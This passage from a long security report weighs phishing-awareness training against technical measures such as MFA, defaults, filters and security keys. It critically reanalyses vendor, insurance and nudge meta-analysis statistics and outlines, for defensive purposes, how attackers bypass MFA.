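The last line gives the study's main result, a 99.22% lower risk with MFA, which depends heavily on the multipliers. The reviewers confirmed ten times as many break-ins without MFA as with it, and the multipliers widen that gap by another factor of twelve. If the reviewers had caught the same share of break-ins in both groups, the reduction would be about 90%. The paper doesn't explain why they caught a much larger share of the break-ins on accounts with MFA, or give the size of the random sample behind the multipliers.

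Nobody assigned MFA at random either. An organisation that sets it up probably also closes unused accounts and bans weak passwords, so its accounts would have been safer anyway. But organisations may also protect their most valuable accounts first, and attackers try hardest to get into those. The first difference makes MFA look more effective than it is, the second makes it look less effective, and the study can't show which is larger.

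Meyer and colleagues also report that 99.17% of the accounts broken into had no MFA. This is a different finding, because it depends on how many people use MFA. If only 1% of accounts had MFA and it did nothing, about 99% of the accounts broken into would still have no MFA.

In a second test in the same paper, the researchers started with 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with the leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. This result is easier to interpret than the first because the attackers had the right password, as at Google, so differences between careful and careless organisations matter much less.

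The failure rate was 1.66% for texted codes, 0.99% for codes from Microsoft's app and 0.97% for the app's prompts. The paper describes text messages as "40.8% less effective", which could mislead a reader. The app's failure rate was about 41% lower, but texted codes still stopped 98.3% of the attacks, compared with about 99.0% for the app. People weren't randomly assigned a method here either, so some of this small difference may come from who used the app.

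For phishing, a bigger limitation is that the 98.6% figure doesn't show how well codes work against a fake page that asks for them. An attacker with a leaked password isn't necessarily in touch with its owner and may have no way of getting a code. The study also had no results for security keys.

### How attackers get round MFA

Attackers have responded in several ways, and a security key stops only some of them.

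The most direct way around a second factor is to relay the login. In this *adversary-in-the-middle* attack, the victim sees a fake page while the attacker passes everything between her and the genuine site in real time. It defeats texted codes, app codes and ordinary prompts, because she completes the real login on the attacker's behalf. In an experiment that Doerfler and colleagues cite, half of the participants handed over a texted code when tricked, but only 8% did so after the researchers improved the warning in the text message. A warning may therefore help, but it still relies on the user reading it.

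An attacker who already has the password can also send one prompt after another until the employee taps yes to make them stop. Some companies now make employees type in a number from the login screen. This keeps a careless tap from approving the login, although a fake page that relays the login can display the number too.

Attackers also steal *session tokens*, which a site gives a user's browser after she logs in so that she doesn't have to log in again on every page. *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (Help Net Security, 2026), which summarises data from the security company Huntress, reports that an attacker with a copy of the token needs no password and triggers no MFA prompt while the session lasts. A relayed login gives the attacker this token, unless the user has a security key, which makes the relayed login fail. But the key doesn't stop malware on her computer from copying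 the token after a genuine login.

In *device-code phishing*, the attacker persuades a user to enter a code on Microsoft's real login page, which gives the attacker's device access to her account. Site binding doesn't prevent this, because she is on the real site when she approves the attacker's request. Something similar happens when she gives a malicious app permission to read her mail. Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report* that such permissions bypass MFA and remain in force after a password reset.

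Finally, attackers can exploit account recovery by pretending to be a user who has lost their phone or key. Every service needs some way to help such users, but if a help desk will register a new phone for anyone who sounds convincing, the account is only as safe as the help desk's checks. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation targeting the keys to the kingdom* recommends that companies using phishing-resistant MFA also control who may enrol a new device.

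### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Microsoft still claimed in a 2025 report that MFA reduces the risk of a break-in by more than 99%. The same report shows how this can be true even though codes fail against a good phisher. More than 97% of the attacks on accounts that Microsoft detected between April and June 2025 were attempts to guess passwords. Theft of session tokens by malware made up 2.4%, relayed logins 0.24%, and attacks on MFA itself 0.003%. A defence that stopped only password guessing would therefore block more than 97% of all the attacks. The overall figure of 99% is very little evidence of how well MFA stops relayed logins.

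Huntress gives a much higher share, with relayed logins making up 18.9% of threats to accounts in its 2025 data, according to Help Net Security. The two companies are probably counting different things. Microsoft's total includes a huge number of guesses, most of which presumably fail, whereas Huntress's list includes what attackers do once inside a mailbox. Relayed logins are rare among all attempts but seem common among the attacks that cause trouble. Mascellino (2026), in *AiTM Phishing Becomes Top Initial Access Threat to Law Firms*, reports that they are now the leading way attackers get into law firms.

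Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing was the starting point for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's incident responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Some of this rise may come from a change in labels, because Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that social engineering, evidently counted separately, fell from 15% to 7%. Together the two categories still rose, but only from 22% to 30%.

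Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, also saw phishing rise, from 35% of the incidents it handled in the first quarter of 2026 to more than half in the second, according to IT-Online's *ID-based attacks rife as phishing, authentication abuse on the rise* (2026). Attackers abused logins in some way in 65% of the second-quarter incidents. Incident responders mainly see attacks that at least partly succeeded, so these figures don't measure how many attacks MFA stopped. They also come from companies that sell security products.

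Device-code phishing has grown quickly, though nobody has published a good measure of how much. Huntress reports a rise of 1,380%, but Help Net Security points out that Huntress compared periods of different lengths and gave no starting number. The security company Push Security counted one or two criminal kits for this attack at the start of 2026 and more than thirty later in the year, according to Centrum.cz's *Antivirus vidí prázdnou stránku, oběť past*. Attackers using one kit, EvilTokens, hit 344 organisations in 16 days.

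On this evidence, any form of MFA is still a strong defence against guessed and leaked passwords, which make up most attacks. Codes and prompts now protect less well against phishing than they used to. Doerfler and colleagues thought prompts did better than texts in 2018 because the prompts showed users an unfamiliar location, but Microsoft now describes attackers who imitate the victim's location. Google's figures of 96% and 99% should not be read as current success rates.

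The design of security keys and passkeys still protects against fake login pages. Large field measurements would be better evidence than an argument from design, but the incident figures don't break down failures by login method. Microsoft (2026) still lists phishing-resistant MFA and passkeys among the best safeguards, and Cisco Talos also recommends them. The growth of session theft and device-code phishing is consistent with attackers moving to methods that keys don't protect against, although attackers would also use these methods against people whose only second factor is a code.

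A company can reduce some of the remaining risk by checking more than the login. Microsoft advises customers to consider the device's location and state as well, so that a stolen token used from an unknown computer may not be enough to get in. Shorter sessions also give a thief less time, but everyone has to log in more often.

### Lock-outs and recovery

The stronger methods require people to have something with them, and often they don't. Google (2019) reports that 38% of users in an experiment had no access to their phone when challenged. Doerfler and colleagues describe an experiment in which Google challenged a random sample of people logging in from familiar devices. Only 35% passed a phone prompt and 45% a texted code. These figures exaggerate the problem, because participants could skip the challenge after five seconds and many probably did so to save time.

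People who had already turned on MFA coped much better. They passed 82% of texted codes, 76% of prompts and 67% of security-key challenges at the first attempt. Most of the others got in later:

| Type of login | Got in during the same session | Got in within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Password only | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| MFA | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| Account recovery | 49.7% | 93.8% |

MFA users therefore had about as much trouble as people with only a password. But most of them had presumably chosen MFA and were used to having their phone or key ready. If an employer requires MFA, some users will be less prepared, at least at first.

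Account recovery is likely to be the largest burden. Half of the people trying to recover an account failed in that session, and only 7% of those asked for a printed backup code could supply it. At a company, many of these people would call the help desk. If one in five employees at a hypothetical 1,000-person firm needs help each year with a lost or replaced phone, and each case takes 20 minutes for both the employee and the help desk, the total is about 130 hours a year.

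The firm could save some of that time by making recovery easier, but this would also make it easier for an attacker to pose as an employee who has lost a phone. Giving everyone two security keys costs more at the start, but an employee who loses one can log in with the other, so the help desk has to make fewer exceptions.

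## Opt-in settings, defaults and requirements

MFA stops most attempts to use a stolen password. The number of accounts it protects depends on whether a company offers it as an option, turns it on by default or requires it.

### Take-up and protection

The best-known figures on take-up come from outside security. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a study of organ donation in which 42% of participants chose to donate when they had to opt in, and 82% when they counted as donors unless they opted out. Among participants who had no default and had to choose, 79% agreed to donate. White also cites a study of a retirement plan that half of new employees joined when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the employer enrolled them automatically.

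In the donation study, requiring people to answer the question closed 37 of the 40 percentage points between the agreement rates under opt-in and opt-out. Most people who did not opt in were apparently not against donating. An employer who hesitates to turn on MFA for everybody could therefore require each person to choose at the next login. The effect might be smaller, though, because MFA takes a little effort at many later logins, while agreeing to donate takes no further effort. White adds that more recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent.

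To see how take-up affects protection, suppose a company of 1,000 people has the same take-up for MFA as the retirement plan did, and its MFA stops 99% of attempts to use a stolen password. An attacker buys the passwords of ten randomly chosen employees.

| How the company provides MFA | Accounts with MFA | Attempts stopped, across all accounts | Chance that at least one of the ten has no MFA |
|---|---|---|---|
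| Opt-in | 50% | 49.5% | 99.9% |
| Default | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Requirement | 100% | 99% | 0% |

A method that stopped only 90% of attempts would stop more attempts overall than the 99% method if everyone used the weaker one and only 86% used the stronger. The last column matters most to a company where one break-in can expose the whole network. The default is much better than opting in, but the attacker will still probably find an unprotected account. Even a requirement usually has exceptions, such as old equipment that can't handle a second login step. If the company exempts 1% of its accounts, the chance in the last column rises from zero to about 10%.

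### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier theory that gives three reasons why defaults affect people's choices. The simplest is *ease*. An office worker whose employer has turned on MFA can keep it by doing nothing, but turning it off means finding the right page and working out what to change.

She may also read the setting as advice. If the IT department chose it, she may assume that people who know more than she does recommend it. In the theory, this is called *endorsement*, and it depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

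The third reason is *endowment*, a reluctance to give up what one already has. People tend to judge a change against what they have now, and a loss usually matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Someone who already has MFA on would lose some protection by turning it off, while someone who has it off would lose some convenience by turning it on.

### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, though one dataset supplied 41,952 of them. Every study compared an opt-in group with an opt-out group. The pooled effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This d is read the same way as the g that Baki and Verma used for training. In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the default raised take-up by 27 percentage points on average.

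Baki and Verma's estimate for email training was also 0.68, but it did not predict results at work well. There is less reason to expect that problem with defaults, because Jachimowicz and colleagues found no significant difference between the results of field experiments and those of laboratory and online ones.

Effects varied widely around the average. The default significantly raised take-up in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly lowered take-up in two. The researchers estimated I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance, at 98%. An employer who knows only the average therefore knows little about what a particular default will do.

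Defaults had larger effects on purchases than on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. Two trained coders also rated how strongly each study's design drew on the three reasons. Effects were larger in studies that drew more on endorsement or endowment. Ratings for ease were not associated with effect size, which is surprising because most people would think of that explanation first.

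That result probably reflects the design of the experiments more than the effect of ease, because few of them varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies often do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. The coders also had to judge the designs themselves, because hardly any of the original studies had measured what participants thought. With all these factors in the model, I² was still 92%.

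Unpublished failures do not seem to explain the large average. A standard check that looks for gaps in the pattern of published results filled in eight apparently missing studies with larger effects, which raised the estimate to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

### The dispute over nudges

A *nudge* changes how choices are presented without removing options or changing their prices much. Examples include defaults, reminders, simpler wording and comparisons with one's neighbours. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges backfire.

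Small studies in their collection tended to report bigger effects than large ones, a common sign that studies that found no effect went unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this by averaging over many statistical models, with more weight on those that predicted the data better. After this correction, the average effect fell almost to zero.

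Their paper has no separate figure for defaults. The closest is for "structure" nudges, which include defaults as well as changes to the range of options and the effort each one takes.

| Estimate | All nudges | Structure nudges, including defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Corrected, all results | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Corrected, only the most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 0.23 |

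Maier and colleagues also found that, for nudges that only provide information, the data fitted "no average effect" 34 times better than "some effect". For structure nudges, the two fitted about equally well, and "some effect" fitted three times better when only the most precise results were included. The paper's title is therefore much too strong when applied to defaults. But the corrected estimate of 0.12 or 0.23, with a range that reaches down to zero, is far below 0.62.

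Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also criticized the original analysis in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They too got averages close to zero, but named defaults as one of the few nudges that could be expected to have larger effects. They cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for this and added no new data.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different interventions at all. The largest effect on food choices came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. An average of this effect and that of a note about the dish of the day doesn't predict anything. They also point out that the corrected estimate for financial nudges is zero with no variation, which would mean that defaulting drivers into a type of car insurance has no effect. They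 find that implausible and doubt the correction. They add that researchers may not bother to publish another large default effect because everybody expects it, which would fit the missing studies in the earlier meta-analysis.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes the related argument, with new calculations, that an average near zero can hide many real effects, some helpful and some harmful. Under the critics' own models, effects in the intended direction average 0.26 or 0.44. The argument is correct, but these averages are less reassuring than they seem. If true effects were spread evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. An employer would still have difficulty knowing beforehand whether a planned nudge will help or harm.

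There is better reason to expect a positive effect from defaults, because 46 of 58 results were significantly positive. But some defaults have almost no effect. The blog post *How effective is nudging? #2* cites one in the Mertens data with an effect of 0.0002.

The evidence on defaults is much the same in the most recent synthesis. The article *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises an analysis of fourteen earlier meta-analyses, in which structure nudges had an average effect of 0.40 and information nudges 0.23, though the difference was not statistically reliable. The overall average of 0.27 again disappeared after a correction for small studies. The article also reports that trials by two government nudge units changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for trials published in academic journals. That gap is weak evidence about defaults, because the main analysis of the nudge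 units' trials left out the only one that changed a default.

### Google's automatic enrolment

In 2021 Google began to turn on 2-Step Verification (2SV), its version of MFA, by default for people who had not done so themselves. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports that by early 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people, had also required 2SV for more than 2 million YouTube creators, and had seen a 50% fall in compromised accounts. Google continued to enrol people after that.

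2SV was already available to those 150 million people, and presumably they had left it off. Their number is therefore a rough measure of how many people don't turn on an optional setting.

Google required YouTube creators to use two-step verification (2SV) and auto-enabled it for everyone else. For the second group, 2SV was a default if they could turn it off again, and Google's contrast between "auto-enabled" and "required" suggests that they could. However, 9to5Google described the whole programme as a requirement. Google's announcement doesn't report the two groups' results separately or how many people turned 2SV off, which is the figure most needed to judge the default.

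Google measured the 50% fall on its own accounts and, according to 9to5Google, compared enrolled users with users it had not enrolled. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Google enrolled people in random order. If it started with people who had a working phone number on their account, they may already have been more active and more careful users. Since Google enrolled people in stages, it could have randomized the order and compared those already enrolled with those still waiting.

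Engadget's *Google says default 2FA cut account breaches in half* notes that Google did not disclose how many accounts were compromised. If attackers would otherwise have taken over two in every thousand accounts, halving the rate among 150 million people prevents 150,000 takeovers. If they would have taken over two in every hundred thousand, it prevents 1,500.

The 50% fall is best read as the gain from adding 2SV by default to accounts that already had some protection, as measured by Google itself. Google's login challenges already covered the people it had not enrolled, so 2SV could only prevent break-ins that those challenges missed. This helps explain why the fall is smaller than the figures of 96% to 99% for codes and prompts at Google in 2018.

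### Who is able to refuse

The same setting can be a default for one person and a requirement for another. Microsoft's security defaults, a set of login protections for organisations that includes MFA, are a default for the administrator, who can turn them off. Employees can't, so MFA is a requirement for them. Studies of defaults therefore help predict what administrators will do with such a setting, but are much less useful for predicting what employees will do.

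GitHub, where programmers store and share code, requires MFA from people who contribute code. A requirement makes more sense there than it would for a private photo album, because someone who steals a contributor's account can put malicious code into programs that thousands of other people use. Those users can't control the contributor's security settings, and the contributor bears little of their loss. Large cloud providers also require MFA for many of the people who administer their customers' systems.

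Take-up is a poor measure of a requirement's success, since it will be close to 100% among the people who stay. More useful measures would be how many accounts attackers took over before and after the change, how many people left, and how many now share a login or get round the rule in some other way. The company that imposes the requirement usually holds all of these figures and has a reason to publish the favourable ones.

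### When defaults fail

A default can fail because people turn it off. With Office macros, criminals persuaded them to, but with MFA the reason is more likely to be irritation. Suppose that turning MFA off takes two minutes and entering a code takes 15 seconds. An employee who logs in once a day would recover the two minutes after eight working days. After that, keeping MFA takes more time than turning it off would have, whereas people are supposed to stay with a default because it is easier. An employer can reduce the effort by asking for codes less often, for example only on a new device, or can make the setting harder to turn off. It should also count how many people still have MFA after six months, because the figure on the first day will always look good.

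*Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes choices that persist once made from behaviour that people must repeat each time, and predicts that nudges suit the former. Nobody has tested this prediction yet. Turning on MFA is largely a choice that persists, but users have to check each login prompt carefully before approving it, and a default cannot do that for them.

Some defaults suit the vendor better than the user. If a program sent its maker a copy of everything the user typed unless the user objected, people would keep this setting for the same reasons they keep MFA. They would not look for it, they might assume that somebody sensible had chosen it, and they would soon get used to it. In the meta-analysis, defaults had their largest effects on decisions about buying products or services, where sellers often choose the default. High take-up therefore shows that a default has a strong effect on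 what people do, but not whether it benefits them.

A vendor may also choose a weak default without meaning to exploit its customers. Customers complain to the vendor when a document stops working, but they bear most of the harm from a break-in themselves. This may be why Microsoft took so long to block macros by default. Users who notice such choices may start to distrust the vendor's other defaults, including the protective ones.

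Finally, a new default may never change existing setups. Microsoft has made new accounts passwordless by default since 2025, but people with older accounts keep their passwords until they remove them. The 86% in the retirement figures likewise refers only to new employees.

Suppose a service has a million accounts, half of them with MFA, and gains 100,000 accounts a year. It starts turning MFA on by default for new accounts only, and 86% of new users keep it on. After three years, 758,000 of its 1.3 million accounts (58%) have MFA, even though the company can truthfully say that MFA is on by default.

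Google avoided this by enrolling people who already had accounts, but that is harder. Some existing users have no phone registered and could be locked out. The endowment effect probably also works against the change, since these users are used to logging in with a password and the code is new to them. A company can warn them well in advance, help them register a second method, and set a date after which nobody can log in without one. The second method is then a requirement, and the company will need enough people on the help desk that week.

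## Comparing the evidence for training with the evidence for technical measures

The argument for moving effort from training to technology has four premises:

1. One more round of training prevents only a small share of failures.
2. Technical measures prevent a large share of the attacks they act on.
3. The gap between those shares is too wide for weaknesses in the studies to explain.
4. An employer can get the extra protection by moving money and staff time from training to technology.

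Randomised trials in three large workplaces support the premise about training. In the best result, failures fell by about an eighth.

The premise about technical measures is true of some measures and unproven for others. Warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds in a randomised trial, and second login steps stopped most attempts to use stolen passwords at Google and Microsoft. But nobody has shown that the 2024 rules for bulk senders reduced the number of victims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents. The most consistent benefits came from closing unnecessary ways into a network and installing security updates quickly. The reviewers conclude that how well an organisation sets up and maintains a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. Some of the apparent benefit of technology therefore comes from careful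 work by IT staff.

### Clicks on tests and real break-ins

The training trials are mostly randomised, but they count unsafe actions on harmless tests. The studies of MFA count real break-ins, but they are mostly observational, and the companies that sell the technology published them. These weaknesses do not all favour the same side.

| Feature of the evidence | Likely effect on the comparison |
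|---|---|
| The control groups had already had some training | Makes training as a whole look weaker, but not the value of one more lesson |
| Failure rates leave out the benefit of early reports | Makes training look weaker |
| Trials use a fixed set of lures, while criminals can pick the best one | Makes training look stronger |
| Organisations with MFA are often more careful in other ways | Makes MFA look stronger |
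| Organisations may protect their most attacked accounts first | Makes MFA look weaker |
| Vendors decide which results to publish | Makes technology look stronger |
| Most recorded attacks on accounts are guesses at passwords | Makes MFA look stronger against phishing than it is |

Counting clicks could bias the comparison either way. At the American university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails but entered login details in 3.0% of cases where the software recorded this. If training reduces both in the same proportion, a drop of 1.7 percentage points in clicks means a drop of about 0.4 points in login details entered. But the proportions may differ. Kumaraguru's second lesson led fewer people to give away information without clearly reducing clicks, whereas the training page tested by Lain and colleagues increased dangerous actions more than it increased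 clicks.

There is some direct evidence that organisations with MFA differ from those without it in other ways. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites one industry study which found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the reviewers suggest that organisations with MFA have better security in general, which also helps them recover.

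Even so, these biases would have to be very large to reverse the ranking. If MFA stopped only half of the phishing attacks it acts on, rather than the 96% or more Google measured in 2018, its effect would still be four times the best relative reduction from training in the large trials. The evidence for warnings avoids most of these problems because Lain and colleagues randomly assigned both warnings and training within the same workforce.

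### What insurance claims suggest

Insurance data come closest to comparing training and technology on real incidents, and they seem to contradict the argument for technology. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matches companies' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each measure, the insurance broker divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the measure were twice as likely to have an incident.

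| Measure | Ratio | Companies with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Testing email attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 | 75% |
| MFA for remote access, administrators and critical data | 1.44 | – |

In Marsh McLennan's analysis, simulated phishing does better than testing attachments or using MFA. Its ratio of 1.76 means 43% fewer incidents, but the large trials found at most an eighth fewer failures. Phishing also doesn't cause every incident, so most of the 43% probably comes from other differences between the companies. Marsh McLennan examined each measure separately and acknowledges that companies tend to adopt several together.

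The same problem affects the other ratios. For MFA on administrator accounts alone, the ratio was 0.85, so companies that required it had more incidents than those that didn't. The requirement is unlikely to have caused the extra incidents. These companies may have been larger, or attackers may have targeted them more often. The high ratio for secure-settings software, 5.58, compares nearly all the companies with the 4% that lacked it, and those companies were probably unusual in other ways.

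Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that training also did well in a 2025 update, with awareness training and phishing tests ranking among the top three measures. Companies with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with other kinds of MFA. By then, between 90% and 100% of companies had some form of MFA, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk*. Too few companies lacked MFA for the data to show how much it protects.

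The insurance figures are too weak to outweigh the trials, but they are a reason not to assume that 99% protection for one account means 99% fewer break-ins at a company. An attacker may need only one account without MFA, and some attacks don't involve a login.

### Reach, take-up and effect

A measure protects people only if it reaches them, they use it, and it works when they do. A simple model multiplies the three:

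protection = reach × take-up × effect

In one round of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees fail and are shown a lesson, and they complete about 24% of these lessons. Employees who complete an interactive lesson have 19% lower odds of failing later. Counting that as 19% fewer failures gives an estimated overall reduction in failures of 0.10 × 0.24 × 0.19 = 0.0046, or roughly 0.5%.

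Out of 1,000 employees, 100 would see a lesson and 24 would finish it. If those 24 had average risk, 2.4 of them would fail the next test without the lesson. The lesson would prevent 19% of those failures, which is about half a failure out of the 100 expected across the whole workforce.

This is only an illustration. Reach grows over time, and 56% of employees had failed at least once by the eighth month. Using 56% instead of 10% raises the result to 2.6%. People who fail are also riskier than average. In the data from Hydari and colleagues, people who clicked on one email made up about an eighth of the recipients but nearly a quarter of those who clicked on the next. A lesson that works on such people prevents about twice as many failures as it does in the model.

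Other simplifications make the estimate too high. The 24% covers all four kinds of lesson, but the 19% applies only to interactive ones, which people completed less often. People who finish a lesson may also have been more careful to begin with. If so, the lesson's own effect is smaller than 19% and could be zero.

The trial's main result does not depend on any of these assumptions, because it compares everyone in the trained groups with everyone in the control group. The trained groups had 9.5% lower odds of failing, about twenty times the model's estimate for one round. Completed lessons therefore probably account for only part of the benefit, and the rest may come from the reminder that phishing exists.

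For texted login codes, reach is the share of phishing attacks that need a password. The table uses the 96% that Google measured in 2018 and assumes the same 50% take-up as the retirement plan that employees had to opt into.

| Measure and assumptions | Reach | Take-up | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of embedded training | 10% | 24% | 19% | 0.5% |
| Required codes; all attacks need a password | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
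| Optional codes; all attacks need a password | 100% | 50% | 96% | 48% |
| Optional codes; half of attacks need a password and codes stop half of those | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

The last row is deliberately pessimistic. Even with all three factors at 50%, codes would do about as well as training did at UC San Diego Health, where it achieved a reduction of about an eighth.

### The chance of at least one failure

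These percentages are averages over many attacks, but an attacker may need only one victim. If each of n recipients independently fails with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 20 recipients independently has a 10% chance of falling for a phishing email, the attacker has an 88% chance of fooling at least one of them. Training that reduces each recipient's chance to 8.3% reduces the attacker's chance only to 82%.

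Recipients are not really independent, because they usually see the same lure. Suppose half of all lures fool 2% of people and the other half fool 18%. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 people fails is now 66%, because the weak lures often fool nobody. The formula also leaves out the benefit of early reports.

The same calculation weakens the case for filters. If a filter stops 99% of phishing emails and judges each one independently, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 500 emails, the chance is above 99%. A filter's judgments are not independent either, since a filter that misses one email will probably miss identical copies of it.

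An email that reaches an inbox causes a failure only if someone falls for it. The next table shows the chance of at least one failure with and without a 99% filter, again assuming independence.

| Attack | Untrained staff (p = 10%) | Trained staff (p = 8.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 emails, no filter | 88% | 82% |
| 20 emails, filter | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 emails, no filter | almost 100% | almost 100% |
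| 1,000 emails, filter | 63% | 56% |

If an attacker sends 20 emails, the filter protects the company far more than training does. With 1,000 emails, the attacker has a better than even chance of fooling someone even if the company uses both, so it also needs something that limits the damage afterwards, such as a security key.

### What the switch would cost

The argument for technology also assumes that an employer can get better protection by putting training time into technical measures instead. A one-hour annual course for 1,000 employees takes 1,000 hours. If each employee instead spent 15 seconds a day entering a login code, the employer would save almost no staff time, because the codes would take about 920 hours over 220 working days, not counting lockouts.

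Asking for a code only on new devices would remove most of that burden. Security keys are quick to use, but the employer has to buy them, replace lost ones and help people register them. Strict filters also take staff time. Some employers are legally required to keep training staff. The trials do not compare the full costs of training and technology, so this is the least tested of the four premises.

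### Attackers adapt

Criminals switched from macro-enabled documents to other file types, and they now steal session tokens to bypass MFA. Critics can fairly object that early results lead people to overestimate how long a technical measure will work.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a test of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures. Researchers picked 200 software flaws at random and checked them against the networks of four hypothetical companies. The scheme fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the flaws that affected those companies. But real attackers choose the flaws that give them the most access for the least effort, so the scheme probably protects real companies much less well.

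Training has the same weakness, because criminals can choose lures that it barely affects, such as the vacation policy email. They can get round training with a better story, but to get round a security key they have to steal a session, deceive a help desk or find some other route into the account. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust old success rates, but not a reason to prefer training.

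### Fraud without a link or a login

Some frauds avoid filters and login checks. Suppose a caller who sounds like the finance director tells the office worker in accounts to pay an invoice into a new bank account. She doesn't visit a fake page or give away a password. None of the measures covered by *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* would stop someone from using AI to imitate a company's leader, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the network.

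*Social Engineering Attacks* (2026), a review of research on how attackers manipulate people, also argues that technology cannot make up for every human weakness. It cites work on the Ethereum blockchain in which detecting phishing emails, even from known sources, required close integration with core systems and a large volume of log data. This shows that detection can be difficult and resource-intensive, but not that trained people would do it better.

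Companies need people's judgement in such cases, but the large workplace trials tested emails with links or attachments, so they do not show that training helps against phone calls or fake invoices. A payment rule may be more reliable. The company could require the office worker to call the supplier on a number the company already has on file before changing any bank details, and to get a colleague's approval for the change. She would not have to recognise the fraud, but she would have to know the rule and be willing to apply it while someone who sounds like a director tells her to hurry. Practising that conversation might be a better use of training time than another lesson on suspicious links.

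### Training and technology as complements

Employers can also combine training with technology, and new controls usually need some explanation. Meyer and colleagues note that the effort of registering a second device and frequently using it can reduce adoption and increase lockouts. Employees also need to know which login prompts to refuse.

Whether a filter makes training more useful depends on how the company counts harm. If one victim is enough to cause a disaster, training is more useful with the filter. Against 1,000 unfiltered emails, it leaves the chance of at least one failure at almost 100%, but behind the 99% filter it lowers that chance from 63% to 56%. If harm grows with the number of victims, training is less useful with the filter, because it prevents an average of 0.17 failures instead of 17.

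Explaining how to use a control is also different from teaching people to spot lures. The need for such explanations is a good reason to give a short demonstration when a company introduces security keys, but a weak reason to repeat a general course every year. The insurance data offer some support for changing the content of training. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that good outcomes were more strongly associated with up-to-date material and realistic simulations than with the number of training sessions, although this is only a correlation.

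### The missing trial

None of these studies randomly assigned employees to either training or a stronger login method and then compared how many accounts attackers got into. Lain and colleagues came closest, but they tested warnings and counted actions on simulated emails.

Real break-ins are rare enough to make such a trial difficult. Meyer and colleagues estimate that attackers broke into about 1% of business accounts without MFA over five months. At that rate, a trial would need about 93,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-eighth reduction in break-ins, but only about 800 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 99% reduction. Ho and colleagues calculated that 2,095 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in click rates.

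Poor records add to the difficulty. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that the lack of good cybersecurity measurements makes it hard to rank security practices by how well they work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* suggests that governments publish more incident data, and describes a 2022 US law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks as an opportunity.

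A large company could still run a useful trial without waiting for enough real break-ins. Suppose all its staff already use login codes and it plans to introduce security keys. It could randomly choose half of its teams to get keys first, and separately choose half to get extra training. About a quarter of the teams would get both, a quarter only keys, a quarter only training and a quarter neither. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would make trained employees less likely to pass the lesson on to the control group, but the trial would need more people.

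Professional testers, working with the company's permission, could then attack all four groups for a year. They would use fake login pages that relay codes, malicious files, phone calls and false invoices, and would stop as soon as an attack succeeded. They could change tactics when an attack failed, as criminals do. The researchers would record how many accounts were entered and payments approved, how quickly somebody reported each attack, how many genuine requests staff refused, and how many hours each measure took. They would need to be independent of the companies selling the keys and the training, and to commit before the trial began to publishing the results.

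## Secure coding: training developers or changing their tools

Software developers are a better guide than office workers to how AI practitioners behave. In experiments, most developers left out an obvious protection until somebody asked for it, even though they had technical knowledge and nobody was deceiving them.

### Storing passwords unasked

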